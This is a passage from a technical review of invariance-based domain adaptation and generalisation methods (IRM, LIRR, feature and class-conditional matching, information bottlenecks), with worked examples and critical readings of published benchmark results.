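Federici and colleagues tested the conditions on Coloured MNIST and two variants of it. Each has two training environments and one test environment, and keeps the pattern described earlier, in which colour is a good guide to the label in training but misleading in the test environment. The datasets differ in what the environment affects:

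- In the original, it affects only the colour. All digits are equally common everywhere, and the three environments are equally likely.
- In the digit-shifted version, it also affects the digit. Digits 0–4 make up 60%, 20% and 50% of the images in the three environments, and the label depends on the digit as before.
- In the label-shifted version, it also affects the label. The lower label makes up 60%, 20% and 50% of the images, and the digit then depends on the label.

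In both variants, the environments have probabilities of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3. These weights balance digits and labels overall in both training and test, so any difference between the methods comes from variation among the training environments.

The violations of each condition across the two training environments are, in bits:

| Dataset | Feature | Feature matching, I(E;Z) | Invariant risk, I(E;Y\|Z) | Class-conditional matching, I(E;Z\|Y) |
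|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Digit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Original | Colour | 0 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Digit-shifted | Digit | 0.091 | 0 | 0.069 |
| Digit-shifted | Colour | 0.009 | 0.024 | 0.011 |
| Label-shifted | Digit | 0.022 | 0.069 | 0 |
| Label-shifted | Colour | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.010 |

(For colour in the digit-shifted set, the first figure printed in the paper is ten times too small. The value here follows from the paper's own probabilities and satisfies the chain rule.)

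The digit is the feature worth keeping in all three datasets. The right condition gives it a violation of exactly zero, but the wrong one can penalise it more than colour, the misleading feature. In the digit-shifted set, feature matching and class-conditional matching both penalise the digit far more than colour. In the label-shifted set, the invariant-risk condition penalises it slightly more.

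Federici and colleagues replaced each image with its digit and colour to find the best result each condition could achieve. This left only 20 possible inputs, so they could compute the mutual information exactly and optimise a table that assigns each input to one of 64 feature values. They then trained neural networks on the images with popular methods based on the same conditions.

| Dataset | Conditions that reduced test loss when optimised directly | Trained networks |
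|---|---|---|
| Original | Invariant risk, class-conditional matching | Most followed the direct optimum closely |
| Digit-shifted | Invariant risk only | Invariant risk minimisation fell far short |
| Label-shifted | Class-conditional matching only | Its adversarial version was unstable and struggled to reduce test loss |

For scale, a predictor that uses only the digit has a test log loss of 0.81 bits in the original set, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss and 2.49 bits for a predictor fitted to colour alone. Federici and colleagues plot the networks' results as curves over a range of penalty strengths, so the shortfalls can't be given as a single number. In the digit-shifted set, adversarial training for either kind of matching came close to its direct optimum, but that optimum was no better than discarding information blindly.

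The paper gives two possible reasons why invariant risk minimisation failed on the digit-shifted set. First, the method's practical form, described earlier, is weak enough that a network can pass the test while still relying on colour. Second, the training signal from the penalty shrank almost to nothing as the penalty's weight rose. Larger batches made that signal less noisy but no stronger. Convolutional networks gave similar results, which suggests that the architecture didn't cause the failure.

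Wang and Veitch ran an even simpler version with two binary features and four training domains. The stable feature agreed with the label 75% of the time in every domain. The unstable feature agreed 80% to 95% of the time in training but only 10% in the test domain. When the label caused the features and class proportions varied from 10% to 90%, invariant risk minimisation kept the unstable feature. The outputs printed in the paper imply a test accuracy of 42.5%, when 75% was possible. Balancing the classes within each domain before applying the same method raised test accuracy to 75%.

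They then reversed one arrow, so that the stable feature caused the label. Now the plain method found the best predictor, and the balanced version learned to output zero for every input. Balancing the classes had destroyed the invariance. When the stable feature is positive, the label is positive 75% of the time in every domain, but after balancing that figure is 88% in one training domain and 56% in another. Researchers often balance classes as a routine step, so it is worth knowing that it can remove the very regularity the method needs. (Wang and Veitch chose settings in which the practical form of invariant risk minimisation has no other known fault.)

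### Stable features and features that flip

*Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where the label causes the features. Its "conditionally invariant components" are features that satisfy class-conditional matching across all the source domains and the target. A label-flipping feature correlates positively with some class in the source and negatively in the target, or the reverse. Fur colour in the earlier example and the feature that the sliding map produces are both label-flipping features.

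With several labelled sources, a method can look for features that match within classes across all of them. Wu and colleagues show that the resulting classifier can act as a check on any other classifier, without target labels. If class proportions are the same in source and target,

target error ≥ source error + (disagreement in target − disagreement in source) − 2·(source error of the invariant classifier)

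where "disagreement" is how often the two classifiers give different answers. The invariant classifier has the same error rate in both domains. In each domain, the disagreement rate differs from the other classifier's error rate by at most that amount, which gives the factor of 2.

Suppose an ear-based classifier is wrong 5% of the time. A fur-based one is wrong on 2% of grass pictures, and the two disagree on 6% of those pictures. If they disagree on 90% of snow pictures, the fur-based classifier must be wrong on at least 76% of the snow pictures. In the paper's rotated-digit experiment, the bound followed the true accuracy closely. In a simulation where the invariant classifier was only about 80% accurate, the bound was too loose to be useful, but restricting it to examples on which that classifier was confident helped.

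The invariant components can also guide feature matching. Wu and colleagues' method, JointDIP, matches the joint distribution of the new features and the invariant components between one source and the target. Fur colour has the same distribution on grass and snow, so matching it alone would not rule it out. But if 80% of dogs have pointed ears and 80% of bears have round ones, pale animals with pointed ears make up 37% of the pictures on grass and 13% on snow. Matching fur colour and ear shape jointly therefore rules out fur colour. Wu and colleagues prove that joint matching implies class-conditional matching if the classes are balanced, the features are linear, the noise is the same in every domain, and the invariant components have a different average for each class.

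Their simulations show how much depends on what the domains share. The figures are target accuracy in percent, averaged over ten datasets:

| Method | All features shift, none stable | Some stable, some shift, some flip |
|---|---|---|
| Training on one source | 56.1 | 58.9 |
| Training on all sources | 54.4 | 75.3 |
| Feature matching, one source | 87.6 | 34.5 |
| Feature matching, all sources | 86.4 | 82.0 |
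| Within-class matching across sources | 55.9 | 81.8 |
| JointDIP | 86.8 | 85.4 |

When no feature is stable, within-class matching can't help, but feature matching does well because it can use the unlabelled target data. When some features flip, feature matching from one source does worse than chance. However, Wu and colleagues designed that source to mislead, and pooling all the sources removed most of the damage.

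They also report that combining within-class matching with class weights raised accuracy from 75.7% to 90.4% on a target where 10% of the labels were positive. Always predicting the more common class would score about 90% there. The reweighted classifier got only 50.3% right on the balanced source data, so it probably did little more than predict that class.

### Does invariance in training extend to a new domain?

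All of these methods rely on the training domains to expose unstable features. Federici and colleagues vary the earlier cows and camels example to show a case where the domains can't do this. If the link between animal and background has no exceptions at any training location, the background predicts the label perfectly and satisfies both the invariant-risk condition and class-conditional matching. No penalty strength will then stop the model from relying on the background, so it fails on images of cows on beaches.

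More varied domains help, but *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* proves that the number required can be large. In its Gaussian model, some features have the same class averages in every domain, and d other features have class averages that change from domain to domain.

For example, suppose two unstable features each have a variance of 1 in every domain. The dogs average (2, 1) in the first training domain and (1, 2) in the second, and the bears average the negatives of these values. Either feature alone is visibly unstable, but the sum of the two averages 3 for dogs and −3 for bears in both domains, with the same variance, so it looks stable. The sum also improves prediction, so a method that looks for the most accurate invariant predictor will use it. In a new domain where the dogs average (−2, −1), their sum averages −3, which wrongly indicates bears.

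A third training domain with dogs at (1, 1) would expose the problem, because the sum averages 2 there. No other weighted sum is stable across all three domains. In general, a weighted sum looks stable if the difference between its class averages, divided by its variance, is the same in every training domain. This condition gives one linear equation per domain, with d weights to choose, so a solution usually exists when there are at most d domains. With more than d domains that differ enough, linear invariant risk minimisation finds the right predictor.

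Class-conditional matching has the same problem. In the example, the sum has the same distribution within each class in both training domains, so it passes that test too. Wu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for domains that differ by shifts in the class averages. Features that match within each class across the sources are only guaranteed to nearly match in the target if the number of sources grows at least in proportion to the number of directions in which the averages can shift. The guarantee also requires the sources to vary in every direction in which the target departs from them, so it doesn't cover a change of camera angle if the sources differ only in lighting, however many there are.

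These results are for linear features and Gaussian noise, and an image model might need fewer or more domains. Still, they make it hard to trust an invariance found across three or four domains without an independent reason, such as knowledge of the causal graph, to expect it to hold in new ones.

### Using a relation that is only partly stable

Requiring a feature to be stable in every domain discards features that would help in some of them. JointDIP relaxes this requirement by looking for features that the target shares with one source. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* concerns invariances that hold in only some of the training domains. Domain generalisation has no target data to show which of those domains a new one resembles, so such an invariance may not hold in the new domain.

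Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, let the relation between features and label change in every domain, as long as part of it stays fixed. They write the probability of a label given selected features as

P_e(y|x) = ρ_y( x, ψ_e(x) )

The function ρ is the same in every domain and can be learned from labelled training data. The function ψ changes with the domain e but doesn't involve the label, so unlabelled target data are enough to estimate it.

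Suppose x is fur colour, and the share of dogs among pale animals varies from domain to domain. Body weight is more stable. In every domain, pale dogs average 30 kg and pale bears 200 kg. If the pale animals in an unlabelled target average 166 kg, then

P(dog | pale) = (200 − 166) / (200 − 30) = 0.2

Here ψ is the average weight of 166 kg, and ρ is the formula that turns it into a probability. The calculation resembles the confusion-matrix estimate of class proportions, but is done separately for each fur colour. None of the three conditions has to hold for fur colour, and the mechanism that produces the label can change.

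The method needs at least one quantity like body weight, whose average given the selected features and the label is the same in every domain, including the target. With three classes, the paper's construction needs two such quantities. The averages also have to differ clearly between classes. If pale dogs averaged 30 kg and pale bears 40 kg, an error of 1 kg in the target average would move the estimated probability by 10 percentage points. Selecting the wrong features can also make the weight relation unstable across domains.

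Goddard and Xiang derive conditions on the causal graph that guarantee such a split, and a bound on target risk that grows with any departure from it. They tested their method in simulations and on data from a light tunnel, an optical device that lets researchers intervene on individual components. It consistently beat the standard and invariance-based methods they compared it with. The light tunnel is a good test of the theory because the interventions are known. When they are unknown, as in most applications, and there are no target labels, nobody can confirm that the part of the relation assumed to be fixed is in fact fixed.

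## How are the two conditions enforced in training, and do they raise accuracy?

I(D;Z) and I(D;Y|Z) depend on unknown distributions, so a training algorithm can't set either to zero directly and can only lower a loss computed from samples. Methods therefore train extra predictors or add penalties whose values serve as proxies for the two terms. The features may then satisfy a proxy condition even though the corresponding term isn't zero.

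### Measuring the match with a domain classifier

Domain-adversarial training uses a classifier C that receives the features and outputs the probability that they came from the source. Li and colleagues use one in LIRR, their method for enforcing both conditions at once. Its matching loss is

L_rep = E_S[ log C(Z) ] + E_T[ log(1 − C(Z)) ]

Training adjusts the classifier to raise this quantity and the feature map g to lower it. If the domains count equally and the logarithms have base 2, L_rep is minus twice the classifier's average log loss. The lowest possible log loss is H(D|Z), or 1 − I(D;Z), so with the best classifier

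L_rep = 2·I(D;Z) − 2

and lowering it lowers I(D;Z). (Section 5.2 of the paper describes this step as making Y and Z independent. That is a misprint for D and Z, since features independent of the label would be useless.)

An actual classifier gives only a lower bound on I(D;Z), so a weak one can make features look matched when they aren't. Suppose background brightness is 0 in every grass picture, and −1 or 1 equally often in snow pictures. Brightness identifies the domain, so I(D;Z) is 1 bit. But a classifier that can only weight brightness linearly does best by giving each domain a 50% probability for every picture, because any weight that helps with bright snow hurts with dark snow. Its log loss is 1 bit, so the estimate of I(D;Z) is zero.

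Adversarial training makes this more likely, because g learns to defeat one particular classifier. A safer check is to freeze the features, train a new and more flexible classifier on them, and measure its log loss on fresh examples. (On its own training examples, a classifier can memorise the answers and overstate the difference.)

Practitioners often rely on weaker checks of the two conditions. *XPASS-Vis* (2026) provides a dataset for predicting how individual people rate the look of images, and benchmarks adaptation methods tuned without target labels. For adversarial methods, the benchmark uses a training schedule that keeps the domain classifier's accuracy around 50%, as a sign that the features have become invariant. However, a weak or unstable classifier would also have accuracy around 50%. The benchmark also requires that adaptation not substantially harm learning on the source,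 which at least rules out a constant feature.

### A shared predictor and a domain-aware one

LIRR estimates the second term by training the two label predictors described earlier, a shared one, f_i, and a domain-aware one, f_d. Their average log losses on labelled data from both domains, L_i and L_d, take the place of the two conditional entropies:

I(D;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|D,Z) ≈ L_i − L_d

The full objective is

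min over g and f_i, max over C and f_d, of  L_i + λ_risk·(L_i − L_d) + λ_rep·L_rep

and both weights are 1 by default. Maximising over C and f_d just means training each of them to predict as well as possible. The features have to support an accurate shared predictor while giving the domain classifier, and the domain-aware predictor, as little advantage as possible.

If every predictor reaches its optimum and the domains count equally, the objective in bits is H(Y|Z) + I(D;Y|Z) + 2·I(D;Z), minus a constant. Consider again the case where dogs make up half the animals on grass and 90% of those on snow, so that no feature can meet both conditions:

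| Feature | H(Y\|Z) | I(D;Y\|Z) | 2·I(D;Z) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 0 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Best matched feature | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Constant | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0 | 1.03 |

The perfect feature has the lowest total loss even though it violates feature matching, because the other two terms outweigh the matching penalty. If λ_rep were above about 2.7, the best matched feature would have the lowest loss instead.

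The proportion of labelled data from each domain also affects which features training selects. Suppose the classes are balanced and the meaning of fur colour flips between grass and snow. If the two domains count equally, the objective is 1.53 bits for fur colour and 1 bit for a constant, so using no feature is preferable to using fur colour. If only 1% of the labelled examples come from snow, the objective for fur colour is 0.52 bits, which makes it look like a good feature. Drawing equal numbers from each domain in every training batch avoids this, but it repeats the few target labels very often.

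The best argument for combining the two penalties is that the matching penalty discourages features that reveal the domain, and such features would otherwise satisfy the invariant-risk condition trivially.

### Two fitted losses can err in either direction

The domain classifier's estimate is always too low, apart from sampling noise. The difference L_i − L_d has no such guarantee. Each loss is at least as large as the entropy it replaces, so

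L_i − L_d = I(D;Y|Z) + (excess loss of f_i) − (excess loss of f_d)

and the estimate is too high or too low depending on which predictor is further from its optimum. Li and colleagues note that L_d should be no greater than L_i, because f_d has more information. That holds for the best predictors but not necessarily for fitted ones.

Suppose that 80% of animals with pointed ears are dogs in both domains, so the true violation is zero. The shared predictor was trained on many grass pictures and gives "dog" a probability of 0.8. Only five labelled snow pictures show pointed ears, three of dogs and two of bears, so the domain-aware predictor gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 on snow. On those five pictures, the shared predictor's log loss is 1.12 bits and the domain-aware predictor's is 0.97, so the estimated violation is 0.15 bits. On new snow pictures, the losses are 0.72 and 0.85, so the estimate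 is −0.13 bits.

Labels are this scarce in the LIRR experiments. One benchmark, Office-Home, has 15,588 images in four domains and 65 classes. One per cent of an average domain is about 39 images, so at least 26 classes have no labelled target example. For those classes, L_i − L_d doesn't compare labels across domains.

Training can also lower L_i − L_d by changing the features in a way that makes the domain-aware predictor f_d worse, without making the label's relation to the features any more stable. If f_d adjusts slowly or learns to ignore the domain, the penalty disappears even though the condition is still violated.

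### The gradient penalty and its failures

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs no second predictor. Its practical form is the weak rescaling test described earlier, written as a penalty on the derivative of each domain's loss with respect to a multiplier w of the network's output:

Σ_e [ R_e + λ·( dR_e/dw at w = 1 )² ]

If one predictor is optimal in every domain, rescaling its output cannot improve it in any of them, so all the derivatives are zero. But zero derivatives do not guarantee that the predictor is optimal, because changes other than rescaling might still improve it. With half the squared error as the loss, the derivative is the average of o·(o − y), where o is the output and y is the label. This average can be zero even when the predictor is not optimal, because errors at different outputs can cancel.

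For example, code dogs as 1 and bears as 0, and let a predictor output 0.4 for round ears and 0.8 for pointed ears, which are equally common. On grass, 40% and 80% of these animals are dogs, so the predictor is exactly right. On snow, 60% and 70% are dogs. The derivative on snow is

½·0.4·(0.4 − 0.6) + ½·0.8·(0.8 − 0.7) = −0.04 + 0.04 = 0

The penalty is zero in both domains, although the label depends on the ears differently in each.

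Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace the weakness to this averaging. The original condition compares the average label at each output with a fixed function of that output, which is the same in every domain. After averaging, the quantity used for comparison also depends on the domain, so the domains no longer have a common value to match. They worked out a small case with one stable feature, one unstable feature and two training domains. Four predictors satisfy the practical condition exactly: the correct one, one that always outputs zero, and two that rely on the unstable feature. One of those last two has a lower training loss than the correct predictor, so even perfect optimisation would lead to it. With ordinary gradient descent and a strong penalty, the result depended on the starting point, and most runs ended at a wrong solution.

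Their alternative compares the average output within each class across domains, which is a weak form of class-conditional matching. In the same small case, its only solution is the right one. However, the analysis assumes that class proportions are the same in every domain.

IRM can also fail because of how its penalty strength is chosen. In *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features*, Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues (2022) trained IRM on the original Coloured MNIST, where always following the digit would give 75% accuracy. When they chose the penalty strength using validation data from the training domains, test accuracy was 16.5%, about the same as the 17.2% of ordinary training. When they used test-domain data instead, it was 67.0%. Colour predicts the training labels better than the digit does, so models that rely on colour score better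 on validation data from the training domains. The well-known success of IRM on this dataset therefore depended on labels from the domain it was supposed to generalise to.

*A Language Anchor-Guided Method for Robust Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) lists benchmark results with a quarter of the labels corrupted, in which IRM is less accurate than ordinary training throughout, by between 1 and 27 percentage points. In the worst case, IRM's accuracy was 37.6%, with a spread of 15.5 points between runs. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) evaluates predictors on the least favourable domain consistent with a causal graph and the source data, instead of on a single held-out domain. IRM did much worse in this evaluation than in the earlier experiments.

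### Adding an information bottleneck

One problem is that a model can use an unstable feature even when a stable one is sufficient on its own. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) give a simple example in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. An animal's shape, coded 0 or 1, determines the label. The background, also coded 0 or 1, matches the label more often than not, but how often varies between domains.

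Suppose a classifier adds twice the shape value to the background value and outputs 1 when the total exceeds 1.5. It makes no mistakes in any training domain, so it counts as invariant under 0–1 loss, and adding more domains of the same kind won't reveal that it uses the background. But if a new domain contains a background with value 2, an animal with shape 0 gets a total of 2 and is misclassified.

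The information bottleneck principle means keeping as little information as possible in the features while still predicting well. If the background agrees with the shape 90% of the time, storing both takes 1.47 bits and storing the shape alone takes 1 bit. Both predict the training labels perfectly, so the bottleneck selects the shape alone. In practice, Ahuja and colleagues penalise the variance of the network's output, which puts an upper limit on its entropy.

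The bottleneck can also select the wrong feature. If the label depends on a combination of two stable features, which take 2 bits to store, and a single unstable feature predicts the noisy training labels better, the bottleneck will keep the unstable one. Excluding it requires an invariance penalty. Ahuja and colleagues therefore combine the two penalties and prove that the combination works whether the stable features contain all or only part of the label information. The proofs assume linear models, and for classification they also require that the stable features in a new domain take only values that occurred in training. They show that no algorithm can guarantee success in classification without this second condition.

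They tested each penalty alone and both together. The figures are test accuracy in percent:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Bottleneck | IRM | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with ten colours | 60.3 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
| Original Coloured MNIST | 16.8 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 67.7 |
| Terra Incognita (camera traps) | 49.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| COCO (photographs) | 22.7 | 31.7 | 18.5 | 25.1 |

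In the ten-colour dataset, the digit determines the label and each digit has its own colour, which becomes random in the test domain. The bottleneck accounts for the whole gain on this dataset. On Coloured MNIST, where colour adds label information that the digit lacks, almost all of the gain comes from the invariance penalty (tuned on the test domain, as above). On the photographs, adding the invariance penalty to the bottleneck lowered accuracy. The combination also failed on a synthetic linear test where the theory favours it. Its error was zero with three training domains, but with six it was 43%, compared with 2% for the bottleneck alone. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that better tuning would help on COCO, but tuning is hard without target labels.

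Li, Shen and colleagues built a different combination, the invariant information bottleneck (IIB), for domain generalisation. They replaced the gradient penalty with the difference L_i − L_d from LIRR, computed between training domains, and left out the matching term. For the bottleneck, the network outputs a mean and a variance for each feature and samples the feature from the distribution they define. The loss includes a penalty when this distribution differs from a fixed reference distribution.

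IIB reached 74.2% on the ten-colour digits, against 71.8% for the combination of Ahuja and colleagues, but the spread between its runs was 4.8 points. The separate effects of its two penalties are unclear. For the two versions with one penalty removed, the paper lists the same pair of test accuracies, 69.52% and 66.93%, on two quite different datasets, so at least one pair must be wrong. Results also depended heavily on the bottleneck's weight. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.001 cut accuracy on rotated digits from 97.3% to 63.2%.

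Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues instead penalise H(Z|Y), the spread of the features within each class. Combined with IRM, this penalty raised accuracy on the ten-colour digits to 85.7%, even when tuned only on the training domains. With the same kind of tuning, it reached 17.5% on the original Coloured MNIST. Their proof assumes that features with a smaller spread within classes predict better, which isn't true in general, since a constant feature has no spread but can't distinguish the classes.

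### What LIRR achieved

Li and colleagues tested LIRR on eleven image-classification tasks from four benchmarks and on three traffic-counting tasks, with labels for 1% or 5% of the target images. The simplest baseline trains on the labelled images from both domains and ignores the unlabelled ones. The others include adversarial matching, IRM and minimax entropy (MME), a method designed for adaptation with a few target labels. Here is a selection of the results with 1% target labels, in percent:

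| Task | Labelled data only | Adversarial matching | IRM | MME | LIRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICO, grass to snow | 70.06 | 83.80 | 78.55 | 87.12 | 86.80 |
| NICO, snow to grass | 80.08 | 81.57 | 78.27 | 79.52 | 84.78 |
| NICO, sunset to beach | 71.37 | 72.69 | 64.58 | 78.69 | 71.85 |
| Office-Home, art to real | 69.20 | 72.20 | 71.13 | 72.66 | 73.12 |
| VisDA, synthetic to real | 76.17 | 78.91 | 80.79 | 80.52 | 81.67 |

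The paper's table does not show LIRR itself winning on every dataset, although the text claims wins on all of them. On sunset to beach, LIRR gained half a point over the simplest baseline and trailed both adversarial matching and MME. MME beat it on three of the four NICO tasks with 1% labels and on all four with 5%.

The claim holds for a version of LIRR with a cosine classifier, which compares the direction of the features with a direction for each class and ignores their length. MME already uses a cosine classifier, so this version of LIRR is the fairer one to compare with it. But the cosine classifier enforces neither condition, and with 1% labels it raised LIRR's accuracy on NICO by 2.9 to 9.2 points. On most tasks, that seems to be more than the invariant-risk penalty contributed. Adversarial matching and IRM did not use a cosine classifier.

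With 1% labels, adversarial matching beat the simplest baseline by an average of 3.6 points across the eleven tasks, and LIRR beat adversarial matching by another 1.4. With 5% labels, these margins were 1.5 and 2.7 points. LIRR beat IRM on every task. With 1% labels, IRM fell below the simplest baseline on three of the four NICO tasks.

The accuracy of adversarial matching from grass to snow fell from 83.80% to 76.13% even though the share of labelled target images rose from 1% to 5%. A variant whose domain classifier also takes the predictions as input has the same accuracy and spread, 82.33 ± 0.59, at both levels, which may be a copying error. The choice of labelled images probably affects accuracy more than the printed spreads suggest.

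On art to real, Li and colleagues also raised the share of labelled target data in steps to 30%. They report that LIRR's margin over other methods grows with more labels, and that with 25% or 30% labelled it clearly beats a model trained on all the target labels and no source data. Their figures support the second claim only at 30%, where LIRR reached 87.0% accuracy against that model's 83.7%. At 25% it scored 82.6%, below both that model and adversarial matching. A gain of more than four points from a few extra labels looks more like noise than a trend.

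For traffic counting, a model trained mostly on frames from one street camera has to count the vehicles seen by another. The mean absolute errors from camera 253 to camera 398 were:

| Target labels | Labelled data only | Adversarial matching | IRM | LIRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.20 | 3.08 | 3.11 | 2.96 |
| 5% | 2.42 | 2.38 | 2.27 | 2.13 |

LIRR had the lowest error in all six comparisons across the three camera pairs, but the improvement was small compared with the effect of more labels. LIRR with 1% labels was off by 2.96 vehicles on average, while the simplest baseline with 5% was off by 2.42. On art to real, however, LIRR with 1% labels (73.1%) was slightly more accurate than the baseline with 5% (72.1%).

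### Benchmarks without target data

The best-known test of these methods in domain generalisation is DomainBed, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released in 2020. They gave many algorithms the same networks and tuning budget, and found that ordinary training on the pooled domains, usually called empirical risk minimisation, was hard to beat. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) contains DomainBed averages over five datasets. Li, Shen and colleagues give averages over seven, and Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Invariance Principle Meets Vicinal Risk Minimization*, over four with a smaller network. In percent:

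| Comparison | Ordinary training | Adversarial matching | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five datasets | 63.3 | 62.6 | 61.6 |
| Seven datasets | 63.2 | 63.4 | 62.0 |
| Four datasets, smaller network | 63.8 | 63.2 | 63.1 |

Most of IRM's deficit in the first row comes from one large dataset, DomainNet, where it trails by seven points. On the other four datasets, the averages of all three methods are within half a point of each other. IIB averaged 64.9% in the seven-dataset comparison, 1.7 points above ordinary training. CORAL, a simple method that matches feature covariances, averaged 65.3% in the four-dataset comparison.

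These numbers are older than they look, because papers in this field commonly copy baseline results from earlier papers. Agreement between such tables therefore does not show that a result was replicated. Zhu and colleagues took most of the figures in their table from a previous comparison, and *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) still lists DomainBed's original accuracies for IRM and adversarial matching on two datasets.

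Zhu and colleagues offer one explanation for the mixed results. Citing earlier measurements, they say that IRM and related methods help when the correlation between features and labels changes, as in Coloured MNIST, but not when a new domain contains feature values absent from training. Most of the photographic benchmarks are closer to the second case, where the invariant-risk condition gives no guarantee.

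Large pretrained models have since changed the comparison. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) started every method from the same OpenCLIP network, an open version of CLIP, and averaged accuracy over the five DomainBed datasets. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 65.5% and CORAL 65.0%. The pretrained network scored 71.5% without fine-tuning, so both methods had lost useful features during training. The best method, which keeps the weights and outputs close to the pretrained ones, reached 78.1%.

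Teterwak and colleagues then split the test images by how well the pretrained network already matched each image to its class name. On the poorly matched images, CORAL scored 45.8%, ordinary fine-tuning 47.0% and the best method 57.1%, compared with 75.8% for a model trained on all domains, including the target. They conclude that current methods mostly exploit what the network learned in pretraining. They didn't test adversarial matching or IRM, and they used recommended settings instead of tuning each method.

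*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) bears more directly on the invariant-risk condition, because it compares a pooled predictor with one that also receives a description of the domain, such as "a pencil sketch". Both use features from pretrained networks, and the test images come from PACS. Knowing the domain usually helped, but for one mid-sized CLIP model accuracy rose only from 96.70% to 96.79%, and for the largest models the gain was marginal or absent. On such features there is little for an invariant-risk penalty to remove. (The comparison concerns accuracy on a held-out domain, so it isn't an estimate of I(D;Y|Z) itself.)

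*High-Rate Mixout* (2025) summarizes the field similarly: methods based on invariance haven't consistently beaten ordinary training under fair model selection, whereas combining several trained models has, by a large margin.

### Benchmarks with unlabelled target data

Feature matching has a better record when the method can use target inputs. In *SKADA-Bench*, Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) compared 20 adaptation methods that don't train a neural network. They tested the methods on 51 source–target pairs of images, text, tables and brain signals, and tuned each one without target labels. On all eight real datasets, CORAL was at least as accurate as a model trained on the source alone, after rounding to the nearest percentage point. It raised accuracy from 54% to 62% on handwritten digits and from 59% to 73% on newsgroup posts. The methods with the best average ranks used simple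 linear transformations, as CORAL does.

More flexible matching was riskier. One method uses optimal transport to move the source examples onto the target distribution. In a simulation where the inputs within each class changed, this method raised accuracy from 66% to 82%. In another, where only the class proportions changed, accuracy fell from 85% to 57%, as the theory predicts for methods that match whole distributions when class proportions differ.

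Tuning is a serious problem here too. Lalou and colleagues tested several scores for choosing settings without target labels. The best one adapts the model to the target, adapts it back to the source using the predicted target labels, and checks whether it recovers the source labels. Its correlation with target accuracy was 0.71, while three other scores had correlations of 0.06 or less. Some methods lost up to 10% accuracy when tuned this way instead of with target labels.

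### Can the gains be credited to the two conditions?

In adaptation, simple feature matching raises accuracy on many datasets without using target labels, and it lowers accuracy in the cases where it should in theory. In the reweighting experiments on digits described earlier, most of the damage from unequal classes also came from the matching term.

The case for the second condition is much weaker. The closest to a controlled test is the comparison of LIRR with adversarial matching, since both use a domain classifier and the same labelled data. But LIRR's default objective contains L_i twice, as the classification loss and in the penalty, so it gives classification more weight relative to matching. That alone could raise accuracy. Comparing LIRR with IRM doesn't isolate the effect of matching either, because IRM enforces the invariant-risk condition with a different and weaker penalty.

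A more convincing experiment would switch off each of LIRR's penalties in turn while keeping the weight on L_i fixed. It could also give the domain-aware predictor randomly shuffled domain labels as a placebo. If accuracy improved just as much with shuffled labels, the benefit would come from having a second predictor and not from invariance. Finally, the researchers would freeze the features and estimate I(D;Z) and I(D;Y|Z) with newly trained predictors and enough held-out target labels. If accuracy rose while neither term fell, the two conditions could not explain the gain.
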